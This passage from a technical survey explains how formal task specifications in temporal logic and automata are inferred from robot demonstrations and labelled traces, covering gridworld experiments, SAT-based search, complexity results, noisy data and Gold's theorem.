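The environment always satisfies some clauses, such as H ¬(red ∧ yellow), which means that the robot never stands on a tile that is both red and yellow. Every tile has one colour, so p and q are both 1 and the clause gets a factor of 1, however many demonstrations there are. Adding the clause to a longer formula doesn't change that formula's p or q. The clause-counting likelihood would multiply the odds by 2 for each demonstration, or by 32 after five, and would do the same for a rule that random actions satisfy 5% of the time.

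The new likelihood keeps the size principle, but it also still rewards habits that nobody required, such as laying the fork before the spoon.

### Searching from the strictest formula

Checking whether five demonstrations satisfy a formula is quick, but computing q is much harder because it involves counting all the ways random actions could satisfy the formula. The search algorithm therefore tries to compute q for as few formulas as possible.

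The learner can use implication to skip some formulas. Suppose every trace that satisfies φ₁ also satisfies φ₂. Then random actions satisfy φ₁ no more often than φ₂, so q is no higher for φ₁. If the same demonstrations satisfy both formulas, p is the same for both, and the formula with the lower q has the higher score. φ₂ therefore cannot score higher than φ₁. For example, "never touch lava or water" implies "never touch lava". If all five demonstrations satisfy the stricter rule, the learner doesn't need to score the looser one.

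The algorithm arranges the candidates in a lattice, a network whose links run from stricter formulas to looser ones, with "false" at one end and "true" at the other. It starts at "false" and works towards "true". At each formula, it counts how many demonstrations satisfy it. If a formula directly before it in the network has the same count, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it computes q and the score, and keeps the best formula so far. The network depends only on the formulas, so the learner can reuse it in another grid.

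In the experiment, the robot already had the rules that it must recharge and avoid lava. A small grammar over the four colours generated 930 candidates for the missing rule, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava". The algorithm recovered the drying rule from five demonstrations in about 95 seconds. It computed q for 172 candidates (about 18%), which took roughly 70 of the 95 seconds, at an average of 0.4 seconds each.

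The grammar as printed cannot produce the reported formula because it does not allow P blue inside a condition. It can produce H(yellow → (¬blue S brown)), which means the same thing if "since" also holds when the robot has never been in water. Perhaps the program used that looser "since", or a slightly larger grammar.

This is one successful run on one grid, with demonstrations the researchers chose, but it does show the appeal of learning a rule that can be joined to known ones with "and". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues contrast such a rule with a learned reward that sends the robot into lava after a small change to the grid.

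### What changes when the robot can slip

The likelihood above is flawed in stochastic environments because it implies that the demonstrator can influence random outcomes. It makes every successful trace more probable, including those that succeed through luck.

If a robot chooses once at random between a safe route that always succeeds and a gamble that succeeds half the time, the probabilities are 0.5 for the safe route, 0.25 for a winning gamble and 0.25 for a losing one, so it succeeds with probability q = 0.75. If the demonstrator succeeds 90% of the time, the likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the successful traces by 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 and that of the failed one by 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. The three probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. According to this model, the demonstrator gambles 40% of the time and wins three gambles out of four, although a gamble succeeds only half the time. A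 real demonstrator with a 90% success rate would have to gamble 20% of the time and lose half of those gambles.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, fix this with a principle from inverse reinforcement learning that Ziebart and co-workers had introduced. Maximum causal entropy requires each action to depend only on what has happened so far. The learner works backwards from the end of the episode:

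- A finished trace has value θ if it satisfies φ and 0 if it does not.
- Before a chance event, the value Q is the average of the values that could follow.
- Before an action, the value V is ln Σ exp(Q), summed over the available actions.
- The demonstrator takes an action with probability exp(Q − V).

The constant θ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions, and the learner adjusts it until the predicted success rate is p. In the example, the gamble has Q = θ/2 and the safe route has Q = θ, so setting θ to about 2.8 gives the required 20% chance of gambling.

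The correction also lets a failed attempt count in favour of the right formula. Under the earlier likelihood, any trace that violates φ gets the factor (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is below 1 whenever the demonstrator does better than chance, however clearly the demonstrator was trying to satisfy φ. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested both likelihoods on a single failed demonstration, in which the agent slips on its way to a yellow tile. The intended task ranked below every alternative they tried, including "no task at all", under the earlier likelihood, but ranked first under the causal likelihood, at more than three times the likelihood of any alternative.

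They then scored seven formulas on six unlabelled demonstrations of the water-and-drying task, in which the agent had a 1 in 32 chance of slipping left at each step. One demonstration failed because the agent kept slipping and could not dry off within the 10-step limit. The scores are natural logarithms of the likelihood relative to random actions.

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
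| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The full task beats the next-best candidate by a factor of e¹², or about 160,000. How much a clause changes the score depends on which other clauses are present. "Avoid lava" scores much worse than random actions on its own and slightly lowers the score of "recharge", but it raises the score by 12 once the drying rule is in place. A learner that added one clause at a time could easily discard "avoid lava" too early. The table also shows that the shortcut from the 2017 search no longer works, because "avoid lava" scores far lower than "true" even though it is stricter and the demonstrations appear to satisfy both.

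### Keeping the computation small

Working backwards from the end could be impractically slow, because with four actions and two outcomes per step, ten steps produce 8¹⁰ sequences, more than a billion. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compress these sequences with a binary decision diagram, a standard structure from circuit verification.

They write every action and chance event as a string of bits, so a 1 in 32 chance takes five coin flips. The formula becomes a yes-or-no function of these bits, and the diagram tests them in the order they occur. It merges any two points from which the future looks the same, such as two routes that bring the robot to the same tile, equally wet, at the same time. It also skips any test that cannot affect the result. For example, nothing the robot does after touching lava matters, so the diagram replaces everything after that with a single "fail". When the diagram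 skips k bits of the agent's choices, the learner adds k ln 2 to the value, which is what those choices would have contributed.

The size of the diagram grows at most linearly with the length of the episode. If monitoring the formula takes an automaton with m states, the published bound for this grid is about 570,000 × m nodes, though m can be exponentially large in the worst case. The actual diagram for the full task had 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build.

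This made it practical to score one formula, but it left open which formulas to score.

### Guessing labels from a detour

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) addressed that problem in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* with a method called DISS, which searches among deterministic finite automata rather than formulas. Such an automaton has a finite number of states, changes state as it reads each symbol of a trace, and accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. Automata can express everything LTLf can, and more.

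In their version of the gridworld, wind occasionally pushes the robot down. One demonstration begins with the robot slipping into water. It then goes out of its way to a brown tile, although a direct route to a recharge tile is available. If the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, this detour would be odd. It would make sense if the direct route were unacceptable. DISS turns this reasoning into a loop:

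1. Sample a small automaton that is consistent with the current set of labelled traces. The set is empty at first.
2. Compute how a demonstrator with that task would behave under maximum causal entropy, and how surprising the real demonstrations are. Surprise here is −ln P(D | φ).
3. Find a point where leaving the demonstrated path would be too attractive, or not attractive enough, to explain what the demonstrator did.
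4. Take a trace that leaves the path there and reverse the label that the current automaton gives it. Add this guess to the set and repeat.

In the third step, DISS calculates how the surprise would change if leaving the demonstrated path at each point became slightly more valuable. If the current automaton implies a 90% chance that the wet robot would head straight for the recharge tile, the robot's actual step towards the brown tile contributes +0.9 to this derivative. If the total at a point is positive, leaving there should be worth less, so DISS picks a trace that takes the direct route and labels it unacceptable. If the total is negative, leaving should be worth more, so DISS looks for a rejected trace to label acceptable.

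Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues find automata with a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values meeting a set of constraints. The solver lists the 20 smallest automata that fit the labels, and DISS picks one at random, strongly favoring smaller ones. Each automaton gets an "energy" equal to its size in bits plus the surprise of the demonstrations, so low energy means high posterior probability. The guessed labels can be wrong, since nobody has confirmed them. DISS therefore accepts some changes that raise the energy, and every ten rounds it returns to one of the best sets of labels so far.

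In the first experiment, DISS received two complete demonstrations and could return any automaton over the four colours. In the second, it received one incomplete demonstration and started with the information that the task involved recharging and avoiding lava. The baselines were a method that listed automata in order of size and a version of DISS that chose the departure point at random.

| | DISS | Random departure point | Listing by size |
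|---|---|---|---|
| Two demonstrations, whole task | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
| One demonstration, missing rule only | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

DISS found lower-energy automata than either alternative, and in far fewer rounds. In the second experiment, it needed fewer than six rounds. In the first, the energy dropped sharply at around round 15, when DISS inferred that touching lava is irreversible. The running times in the table somewhat overstate DISS's speed, because planning for each new automaton took up most of the time in every method and DISS often returned to automata it had already tried.

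Both of the best automata contained the drying rule. Neither matched the true task exactly, partly because some tasks lead to nearly the same behaviour in this grid. The researchers also made the problem easier by removing uncoloured tiles from the traces and merging repeated colours, so the automata did not have to account for how long the robot stayed anywhere.

The basic method can also go wrong if two actions have the same effect. If the last action of a good demonstration has an equivalent, DISS may classify the equivalent action as a mistake, and so label the demonstration itself unacceptable. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose treating actions as identical until some candidate task gives them different values.

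### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2025) combines the labels that DISS guesses from the demonstrations with labels from a language model given a description of the task. The learner finds two automata that fit the labels so far, picks a trace on which they disagree, and asks the model whether that trace is acceptable. The model must answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

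In the running example from the 2024 version of the paper, the person describing the task mentions recharging and lava but forgets about drying off. The demonstrations can fill that gap. Neither the description nor the demonstrations alone consistently led to the right automaton. Letting the model answer "unsure" also improved the results, because without that option it often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then made up an answer. When the researchers asked a model in early 2024 to write the whole automaton directly, the result looked almost random. Current models would probably do better.

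Researchers can also make up for missing evidence by stating part of the task in advance, as the original experiment did with lava. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) starts from demonstrations and a known safety formula. Every trace that violates the formula acts as a negative example, so one formula can stand in for infinitely many bad demonstrations. The method returns an automaton whose probabilities represent the demonstrator's preferences among the acceptable ways of doing the task.

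A third line of work examines how much behaviour a learner must see to be sure of the task. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, study reward machines, which are automata that pay a reward on each transition. Like the gridworld work, they assume a demonstrator who balances reward against entropy. Their main observation is that if the agent behaves differently in the same place after two different histories, the machine must be in a different state after each. For example, a robot next to a recharge tile might act differently when wet than when dry. A SAT solver then finds the smallest machine that ends in different states for every such pair of histories.

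They prove that this recovers a machine that leads to the same behaviour as the true one, provided the learner knows the agent's action probabilities for all histories up to a length equal to the number of places times the square of the maximum number of machine states. For patrolling four rooms on a 4 × 4 grid, this length is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but in practice six steps were enough. In another test, a robot stacking blocks had to avoid one arrangement, but the smallest machine that fitted its behaviour left that rule out. The robot had nothing left to gain after either success or failure and acted at random in both cases, so the two outcomes looked the same.

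In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay drop the assumption that the labelling function is given. Their learner sees only which cell the agent is in, and must infer both the reward machine and which cells share a label. It starts with short histories, then queries pairs of longer ones on which the remaining candidates are evenly split. In a warehouse task with a pickup point, a drop-off point and a danger zone, more than 150,000 candidates fitted the short histories, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them. With the better of two settings, all 15 trials narrowed these to the true machine once the histories reached 12 steps. Choosing pairs at random had ruled out almost no candidates after 20 steps.

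The learner recovers the groups of cells but not their meanings, so a person would still have to recognise that one group is the danger zone. It also needs the agent's exact action probabilities after each history it queries. Five demonstrations are far too few to estimate these, and Shehab and colleagues describe the method as a foundation rather than a practical tool. The method also doesn't handle faulty sensors, because although wind moves the robot in these gridworlds, the learner is always given the robot's correct position. Fahim and colleagues address recordings that may be wrong, and their formulas came closer to the true ones than those of SAT-based methods that assume every trace is correct.

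## Separating good traces from bad with the smallest formula

The gridworld learners had to infer from demonstrations alone what the demonstrator was avoiding. The problem is more direct when someone has also labelled some traces as unacceptable, because the learner can search for a formula consistent with every label. Researchers call this passive learning because the learner works only from the labelled traces it is given.

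### Why the formula has to be small

Suppose a robot serves tea. The proposition *a* means that it is putting down a cup, and *b* means that it is pouring. A person has labelled four traces:

- Good 1: {a}, {b}
- Good 2: { }, {a}, {b}
- Bad 1: {b}, {a}
- Bad 2: { }, {b}, {a}

Finding some consistent formula takes no search at all. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, give a recipe that always works as long as no trace has both labels. For each pair of a good and a bad trace, describe the first moment at which they differ. Then join the descriptions for each good trace with "and", and join the results with "or" (∨). Good 1 differs from both bad traces at the first moment, because it contains *a*. Good 2 differs from Bad 1 at the first moment, because it lacks *b*, and from Bad 2 at the second, because it contains *a*. The recipe gives

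a ∨ (¬b ∧ X a)

This formula fits all four traces, but it only lists what sets them apart. If the robot waits one moment longer before putting down the cup, it produces the trace { }, { }, {a}, {b}, which violates the formula. More examples would mostly make the list longer. Neider and Gavran therefore look for a consistent formula of minimal size, which they also expect to be easier for people to read.

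If a negated proposition counts as one node, the formulas of size 1 are a, b, ¬a and ¬b. The best of these are a, which wrongly rejects Good 2, and ¬b, which wrongly accepts Bad 2. A formula of size 2 puts one temporal operator in front of one of these formulas. Every formula with F accepts all four traces, every formula with G rejects all four, and every formula with X rejects one of the good traces.

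At size 3, two quite different formulas fit:

- ¬b U a: the robot does not pour until it has put down a cup.
- F G b: on a finite trace, the robot is pouring at the last moment.

If the robot puts down the cup, pours and then stops, the trace {a}, {b}, { } satisfies only the first formula. If it pours, puts down the cup and pours again, the trace satisfies only the second. A person could decide between the formulas by labelling either trace. Size alone doesn't determine which to choose, and Neider and Gavran state no preference among minimal formulas.

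The result can also depend on how formula size is counted. Neider and Gavran count *b* and ¬b as two separate nodes, which makes ¬b U a a formula of size 4. Under this count, the only consistent formulas of size 3 are F G b and G F b, which mean the same thing on finite traces. A learner that counts this way would infer that the robot has to finish by pouring, and would miss the rule about order.

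### Turning the search into a satisfiability problem

Neider and Gavran find a smallest formula with a SAT solver. For a chosen size n, they write a set of true-or-false constraints that has a solution exactly when some consistent formula of size n exists. They number the nodes from 1 to n so that every node has a higher number than its children and the root is node n. Three kinds of variables describe the formula:

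- x(i, λ) is true if node i carries the label λ, which is a proposition or an operator.
- l(i, j) is true if node j is the left child of node i.
- r(i, j) is true if node j is the right child of node i.

Constraints on these variables ensure they describe a valid formula. Every node has exactly one label, every node after the first has exactly one left child and one right child, and node 1 is a proposition. The encoding ignores any children that an operator doesn't need.

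A fourth kind of variable, y(i, t), records whether the part of the formula rooted at node i is true at moment t. Each trace has its own set of these. For ¬b U a, with ¬b treated as a single label, two of the traces give the following values (1 is true, 0 is false):

| Node | Good 2: { }, {a}, {b} | Bad 2: { }, {b}, {a} |
|---|---|---|
| 1: ¬b | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 2: a | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 3: node 1 U node 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

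The constraints for each operator encode its definition. For example, if node i is an X, its value at moment t must equal its child's value at t + 1. Finally, the root must be true at the first moment of every good trace and false at the first moment of every bad one. In the table, the first entry in the bottom row is 1 for Good 2 and 0 for Bad 2, as required.

The program starts with n = 1 and passes the constraints to the solver. If they have no solution, it adds 1 to n and tries again. The first solution gives a smallest consistent formula, because the solver has already ruled out every smaller size. The loop must stop, since n never needs to exceed the size of the formula from the recipe.

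Unlike the dinner-table method, this one needs no template, and Neider and Gavran believed theirs was the first to learn unrestricted LTL formulas without one. Users can still restrict the formula's shape by adding constraints on x, l and r. They can also ask for more formulas that fit, which would show both readings of the tea-serving traces. The drawback is that the encoding can grow with the cube of both the formula's size and the length of each trace.

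### How hard it is to find the smallest formula

Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, began the study of how hard this problem is. They posed it as a yes-or-no question: given some good traces, some bad traces and a number k, is there a consistent formula of size at most k?

For most sets of operators, the question is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. That would mean P = NP, which most researchers expect is false.

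*The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) contains a short proof of hardness. A robot with four sensors, whose runs each last a single moment, can illustrate it. In the one bad run, no sensor fires. In one good run, sensors 1 and 3 fire, and in another, sensors 1, 2 and 4 fire. The formula "sensor 1 fires" separates the good runs from the bad one with a single node. If the good runs had no sensor in common, the formula would need an "or".

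Joining h sensors with "or" takes 2h − 1 nodes, so the smallest formula of this kind uses the fewest sensors such that at least one of them fires in every good run. Choosing those sensors is the hitting set problem, which Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. Other kinds of formulas don't help:

- A formula that mentions h sensors needs at least 2h − 1 nodes, whatever operators it uses.
- If a formula mentions none of the sensors that fire in some good run, it has the same value on that run as on the bad run, so it cannot separate them.

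A fast algorithm for finding smallest formulas would therefore also solve the hitting set problem quickly. The proof doesn't use the temporal part of the logic, because all the difficulty comes from choosing which propositions to mention.

*Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) shows that the problem remains hard even with a small, fixed vocabulary. In the paper's setting, exactly one proposition is true at each moment, and formulas use neither negation nor "until". The paper classifies every combination of the remaining five operators.

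| Operators allowed | Fixed vocabulary | Vocabulary may grow with the input |
|---|---|---|
| Only F, G and X; only ∧ and ∨; or only G and ∧ | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| F and ∨ | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Any set that includes X with ∧, X with ∨, F with ∧, or G with ∨ | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The NP-completeness results for a fixed vocabulary need only two or three propositions. The easy combinations are easy because they can express little. With only F, G and X, for example, every satisfiable formula reduces to a statement about one proposition, such as "*a* holds from the third moment on", so a program can try every such statement.

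Mascle and colleagues leave open whether the problem with "until" is NP-complete in their setting. Bordais and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete as soon as formulas may use any one binary operator, including "until", without limit. The two results are compatible because Bordais and colleagues use a different setting, in which the vocabulary can grow with the input, several propositions can be true at once and traces are infinite. Even "or" on its own makes the problem NP-complete in that setting, but not in the setting of Mascle and colleagues.

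### Settling for nearly the smallest

A user might accept a formula somewhat larger than the smallest one. For formulas built only from X and ∧, Mascle and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm whose output is always less than three times the minimal size.

Such a formula checks what is true at certain moments. If it checks w moments and the last is moment L, counting from 1, its size is L + 2(w − 1). Since w cannot exceed L, the size is at most 3L − 2. If the smallest consistent formula has its last check at moment L, its size is at least L, so any consistent formula with no checks after L is less than three times as large. The algorithm tries every possible L. For each one, it repeatedly adds the moment that rejects the most remaining bad traces. It then returns the smallest formula found across all values of L.

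Fijalkow and Lagarde claimed in 2021 that no polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee a factor better than about log n for this fragment, where n is the number of traces. Mascle and colleagues withdrew the claim because the proof covered only the number of moments checked, not the rest of the formula's size. They do prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a formula arbitrarily close to the minimum size.

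The best possible guarantee is weaker for F with ∧ when the vocabulary can grow. The best factor a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee then grows at least as fast as the natural logarithm of the number of bad traces, again unless P = NP. For most other hard fragments, nobody knows any guarantee.

Limiting the number of binary operators helps more. Bordais and colleagues prove that if formulas may contain at most a fixed number of "ands", "ors" and similar connectives, and no "until", the problem needs only logarithmic memory and therefore polynomial time. Long chains of the other operators can be simplified because F F means the same as F, F G F means the same as G F on infinite traces, and every X can move to the front. The number of different chains up to a given length therefore grows only in proportion to that length. Limiting the binary operators also limits the number of places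 where chains can appear, so the number of formulas is polynomial and a program can check them all. The same argument works with a fixed number of "untils", although their theorem doesn't include that case. The exponent rises with every binary operator allowed, so in practice the limit has to be low.

### What this means for short robot tasks

The worst-case hardness results imply that no algorithm can find the smallest formula in polynomial time for every set of traces, unless P = NP. The smallest formula may still be easy to find for traces from a typical household task, and finding a larger consistent formula may also be easy.

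For a fixed formula size, exhaustive search time grows only linearly with the amount of data. The main obstacle is the number of formulas. With two propositions and the operators F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, there are 658 formulas of size 5, about 4.3 million of size 10 and about 40 billion of size 15.

The delivery rule G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) has seven nodes, so a computer can search exhaustively for rules like it. The 12-clause dinner-table specification has at least 35 nodes, far too many for such a search. Shah and colleagues could infer it because their template had already fixed almost all of its structure. For short tasks with a few propositions, then, NP-completeness matters much less than the problem in the tea example, where the computer finds the smallest formulas instantly but they specify different tasks.

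### How far solvers scale

Neider and Gavran tested their SAT method on 192 sets of traces they generated from nine common specification patterns. Each trace had length 10 and included one irrelevant proposition. The method handled large sets, but it often ran out of time once the combined length of the traces passed about 2,000, or roughly 200 traces.

To go further, their second method gives up the guarantee of minimality. It runs the SAT search on small random subsets of the traces, then combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that classifies every trace correctly. With subsets of three good and three bad traces, it finished all 192 sets in an average of 21 seconds. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the minimal ones. About 70% were the same size, though a few were four times as large. Often, a formula learned from one small subset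 was the one that had generated the data. A few well-chosen examples can therefore carry most of the information, which is encouraging for robotics, where labels are hard to obtain.

Enumeration is the main alternative to SAT. A program builds formulas in order of size and stores a row of values for each one, recording whether it is true at every moment of every trace. It can compute a larger formula's row from the rows of its parts. The four tea-serving traces have ten moments in total, so there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different rows. Two formulas with the same row are interchangeable on these traces, so the program needs to keep only the smaller one. Enumeration repeats the same simple operation on many rows, which suits graphics processors (GPUs).

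Mascle and colleagues report that such enumeration runs efficiently on GPUs, citing Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024). They also report that algorithms designed for particular fragments of LTL work best in practice. One example they give is the set of anytime algorithms by Raha and co-workers (2022), which can stop at any point and return the best formula found so far. Bordais and colleagues mention other methods that combine neural networks with logic to learn from noisy data.

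In their 2026 experiments, Fahim and colleagues ran a solver-based learner on ten small problems with two or three propositions and corrupted traces. The learner took between 0.03 and 8.2 seconds per problem but recovered none of the ten formulas.

### Wrong labels

If a learner must classify every trace correctly, a single wrong label can lead it to a larger or wrong formula. Gaglione and co-workers (2022) relax this requirement with MaxSAT, a version of the satisfiability problem in which some constraints are optional. They make only the constraints that match the formula to each label optional, keeping those that define the formula and its truth values mandatory, and the solver violates as few of the optional ones as it can. The learner then returns the smallest formula whose share of misclassified traces stays within a chosen limit.

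The limit on misclassified traces needs to be set carefully, because a learner that prefers small formulas will misclassify as many traces as it is allowed to if that makes the formula smaller. If it may misclassify one of the four tea-serving traces, it no longer needs a formula of size 3 and can return a ("the robot starts by putting down a cup") or ¬b ("the robot does not start by pouring"). It then loses the rule about order, even though all four labels were correct.

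### Wrong readings

A single error in a trace can rule out the correct formula. Suppose a camera misses the cup in Good 2 and records { }, { }, {b}. The correct formula, ¬b U a, rejects this trace because *a* never happens. The wrong formula, F G b, still fits all four traces, and no smaller formula does.

Fahim and colleagues' method can repair this because the formula has to fit only one trace from the group around each recording. Setting k = 1 allows one wrong fact (a Hamming distance of 1), so the group for the faulty recording includes the true trace, { }, {a}, {b}, and ¬b U a fits again.

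But the same group contains {a}, { }, {b}, in which *a* is true at the start. The one-node formula *a* therefore also fits every group, and the learner would choose it because it is the smallest. Allowing for errors in the readings can thus lead to a formula with no temporal operators, just as allowing for errors in the labels can.

Something like this may have happened in the experiments. Fahim and colleagues generated traces from a known formula, corrupted them and compared three learners:

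- a MaxSAT learner that allows only for wrong labels
- the same learner with a list of propositions that the formula has to mention
- their own method, which can also use such a list

The first problem was an air-conditioning rule, G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC), which means that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next moment. They corrupted the traces in four ways and let the learners misclassify up to a quarter of them. In three cases, their method returned G(AC → occupied), "the air conditioning is on only when the room is occupied". This reverses the direction of the rule and leaves out the temperature. Never turning on the air conditioning satisfies this formula, even when the room is hot and occupied, which the true rule forbids. In the fourth case, the method returned a nested formula that is hard to interpret.

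The other six problems used standard patterns. The table shows three of them.

| True formula | MaxSAT | MaxSAT with list | Fahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(p → G q) | ¬p | p → G q | G(p → q) |
| F p → (¬q U p) | p | (q → p) U p | ¬q U p |
| G ¬q | G q | ¬q | ¬q |

None of the learners recovered the true formula in any of the ten cases. Fahim and colleagues say their method partly recovered the temporal relationships in five of the six standard patterns, but for two of the six it returned a single proposition or its negation, with no temporal operator. They describe the results as preliminary.

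Their method produced more sensible formulas than plain MaxSAT, but much of that improvement seems to come from the list of required propositions. In the second row of the table, (q → p) U p is equivalent to ¬q U p, because p is false at every moment before it first becomes true. If such equivalents are counted, MaxSAT with the list did as well as the new method in five of the ten cases, and it never took more than 6 seconds. The new method took between 4 and 73 seconds on every problem but one.

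The extra time is likely to grow quickly, because the solver has to track the formula's truth value on every trace in every group. A trace with ten moments and three propositions contains 30 facts. Its group has 31 members if one fact may be wrong, 466 if two may be, and almost 32,000 if four may be.

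## Why successful demonstrations leave several formulas standing

Even when every reading and every label is correct, a few demonstrations usually fit many formulas. Suppose a person lays a plate and then a bowl. The proposition *plate* is true at the moment a plate goes down, and *bowl* is true at the moment a bowl goes down, so the trace is {plate}, {bowl}. All four of these formulas accept it:

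- true: any behaviour is acceptable.
- F plate ∧ F bowl: both eventually go down.
- ¬bowl U plate: no bowl until the plate.
- G(plate → X bowl): a bowl comes directly after each plate.

Two further traces are enough to tell all four apart.

| New trace | true | Eventually both | No bowl until the plate | Bowl directly after each plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {bowl}, {plate} | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
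| {plate} | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |

The bowl-first trace separates "true" and "eventually both" from the two rules about order. The trace that stops after the plate separates "true" from "eventually both" and also separates "no bowl until the plate" from "directly after". If a person labelled both traces, exactly one of the four formulas would remain, whatever the labels.

A demonstrator who always does the task correctly can't provide all of this information. Every demonstration is a trace that the true rule accepts, and it eliminates only the formulas that reject that trace, so no demonstration can eliminate the formula "true", which accepts every trace.

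### Why formulas tie

Some formulas fit the demonstrations equally well because they mean the same thing. F plate ∧ F bowl accepts exactly the same traces as F(plate ∧ F bowl) ∨ F(bowl ∧ F plate), so choosing the longer one only makes the specification harder to read. Whether two formulas are equivalent can depend on whether the traces are finite or infinite. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (Ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of G X p, which some infinite traces satisfy. No finite trace satisfies it, because the last moment has no next moment, so on finite traces the formula is equivalent to "false".

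Other formulas differ only on traces that cannot occur. Suppose the bowls sit underneath the plates in the cupboard, so nobody can lay a bowl before a plate. "No bowl until the plate" then accepts the same possible traces as "eventually a plate". Roy and Huang call such formulas equivalent relative to an environment. If L(E) is the set of traces that the environment E allows, and L(φ) and L(ψ) are the sets that the two formulas accept, the condition is

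L(E) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = ∅

where △ picks out the traces that exactly one of the formulas accepts.

Roy and Huang's test environments include DoorKey, a small gridworld in which the agent needs a key to open a door on the way to its goal. Their target formulas include both "reach the goal" and "get the key, then reach the goal". The agent can't reach the goal without the key, so the same runs satisfy both formulas, which makes them equivalent relative to DoorKey. Roy and Huang count a learning attempt as successful if the learned formula is equivalent to the target in this sense, so a learner could return "reach the goal" for both targets and be counted as successful each time.

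The remaining ties are between formulas that differ on possible traces the learner has not seen. The four table-laying formulas are tied in this way if the person is free to lay the bowl first or to stop after the plate. These are the only ties that more data from the same environment can break. They can be hard to tell from ties that the environment causes, because a learner that samples a thousand runs without finding a disagreement may have missed one. Roy and Huang's guarantee therefore requires a complete search of the possible traces.

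### Gold's theorem

Choosing among the remaining formulas may also require the right kind of data. In 1967, Gold proved that for many infinite concept classes, no number of positive examples is enough. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a short version of the proof. In this setting, the learner receives an endless sequence of acceptable traces, in which every acceptable trace appears at least once, and guesses a formula after each one. It succeeds if it eventually guesses the right formula and never changes its guess.

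Consider the rules "a bowl goes down within the first n moments", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, together with the rule "a bowl eventually goes down". Each numbered rule accepts everything the previous one accepts and more. "Eventually" accepts a trace exactly when some numbered rule does. The following procedure defeats any learner:

1. Show the learner traces that satisfy rule 1 until it guesses rule 1. If it never does, it cannot learn rule 1.
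2. Add traces that satisfy rule 2 until it guesses rule 2, then move on to rule 3, and so on.
3. If the learner keeps up forever, it changes its guess infinitely often. It therefore never settles on "eventually", although that is the rule that fits the whole sequence.
4. If the learner stops keeping up, perhaps because it jumps to "eventually", stay with the current numbered rule forever. The learner then fails on that rule.

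The theorem applies to every learner, even one with unlimited memory or built-in preferences. Preferences only affect which rules a learner misses. In this class, a learner that always guesses the strictest consistent rule can learn every numbered rule but never "eventually", while one that always guesses "eventually" learns only that rule.

Learning a language from examples is difficult because of how the candidate languages overlap. Johnson makes this point to correct several cognitive scientists who thought Gold had shown that some languages are too complex to learn this way. Even an infinite class is easy to learn if no two of its rules accept the same trace, because one example then identifies the rule.

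Gold's standard is strict because the learner has to succeed for every possible order of examples, even one designed to mislead it. If the demonstrations are random draws, the frequency of each kind of trace provides further evidence, and the size principle relies on this.

The theorem doesn't apply to a finite concept class because such a class can't contain an endless chain of ever looser rules. The learner can always guess a consistent formula that has no stricter consistent alternative in the class. Any formula that rejects an acceptable trace is ruled out when that trace appears. The remaining formulas accept everything the true formula accepts, so the true formula is the strictest of them and the learner settles on it.

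In the table-laying class, suppose the intended rule is "no bowl until the plate". One more demonstration, {plate}, eliminates "eventually both" and "directly after". That leaves "true" and "no bowl until the plate", which is the stricter of the two. If the intended rule is instead "true", the person has to demonstrate both {plate} and {bowl}, {plate}. Someone who always lays the plate first out of habit will never demonstrate the bowl-first trace, so the learner will keep a rule the person didn't intend.

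### Choosing the strictest formula within a size limit

*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* applies this strategy to LTLf formulas up to a size limit n, using a criterion that Avellaneda and Petrenko proposed for automata in 2018. The learned formula must accept every demonstration, and no stricter formula within the limit may also accept them all. Without the limit, the best formula would accept the demonstrations and nothing else.

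The main algorithm starts with "true" as its current formula and an empty list of artificial bad traces. It then repeats these steps:

1. A solver looks for a formula within the size limit that accepts every demonstration and rejects every trace on the list. The formula must also reject at least one trace that the current formula accepts.
2. If the new formula is stricter than the current one, it becomes the current formula.
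3. If it is not stricter, it must accept some trace that the current formula rejects. The algorithm adds that trace to the list, which rules out the new formula.
4. When the solver finds no more formulas, the algorithm returns the current one.

(The published pseudocode describes the added trace the other way round, as one that the current formula accepts and the new one rejects. Such a trace would not rule out the new formula, so this is probably a slip.)

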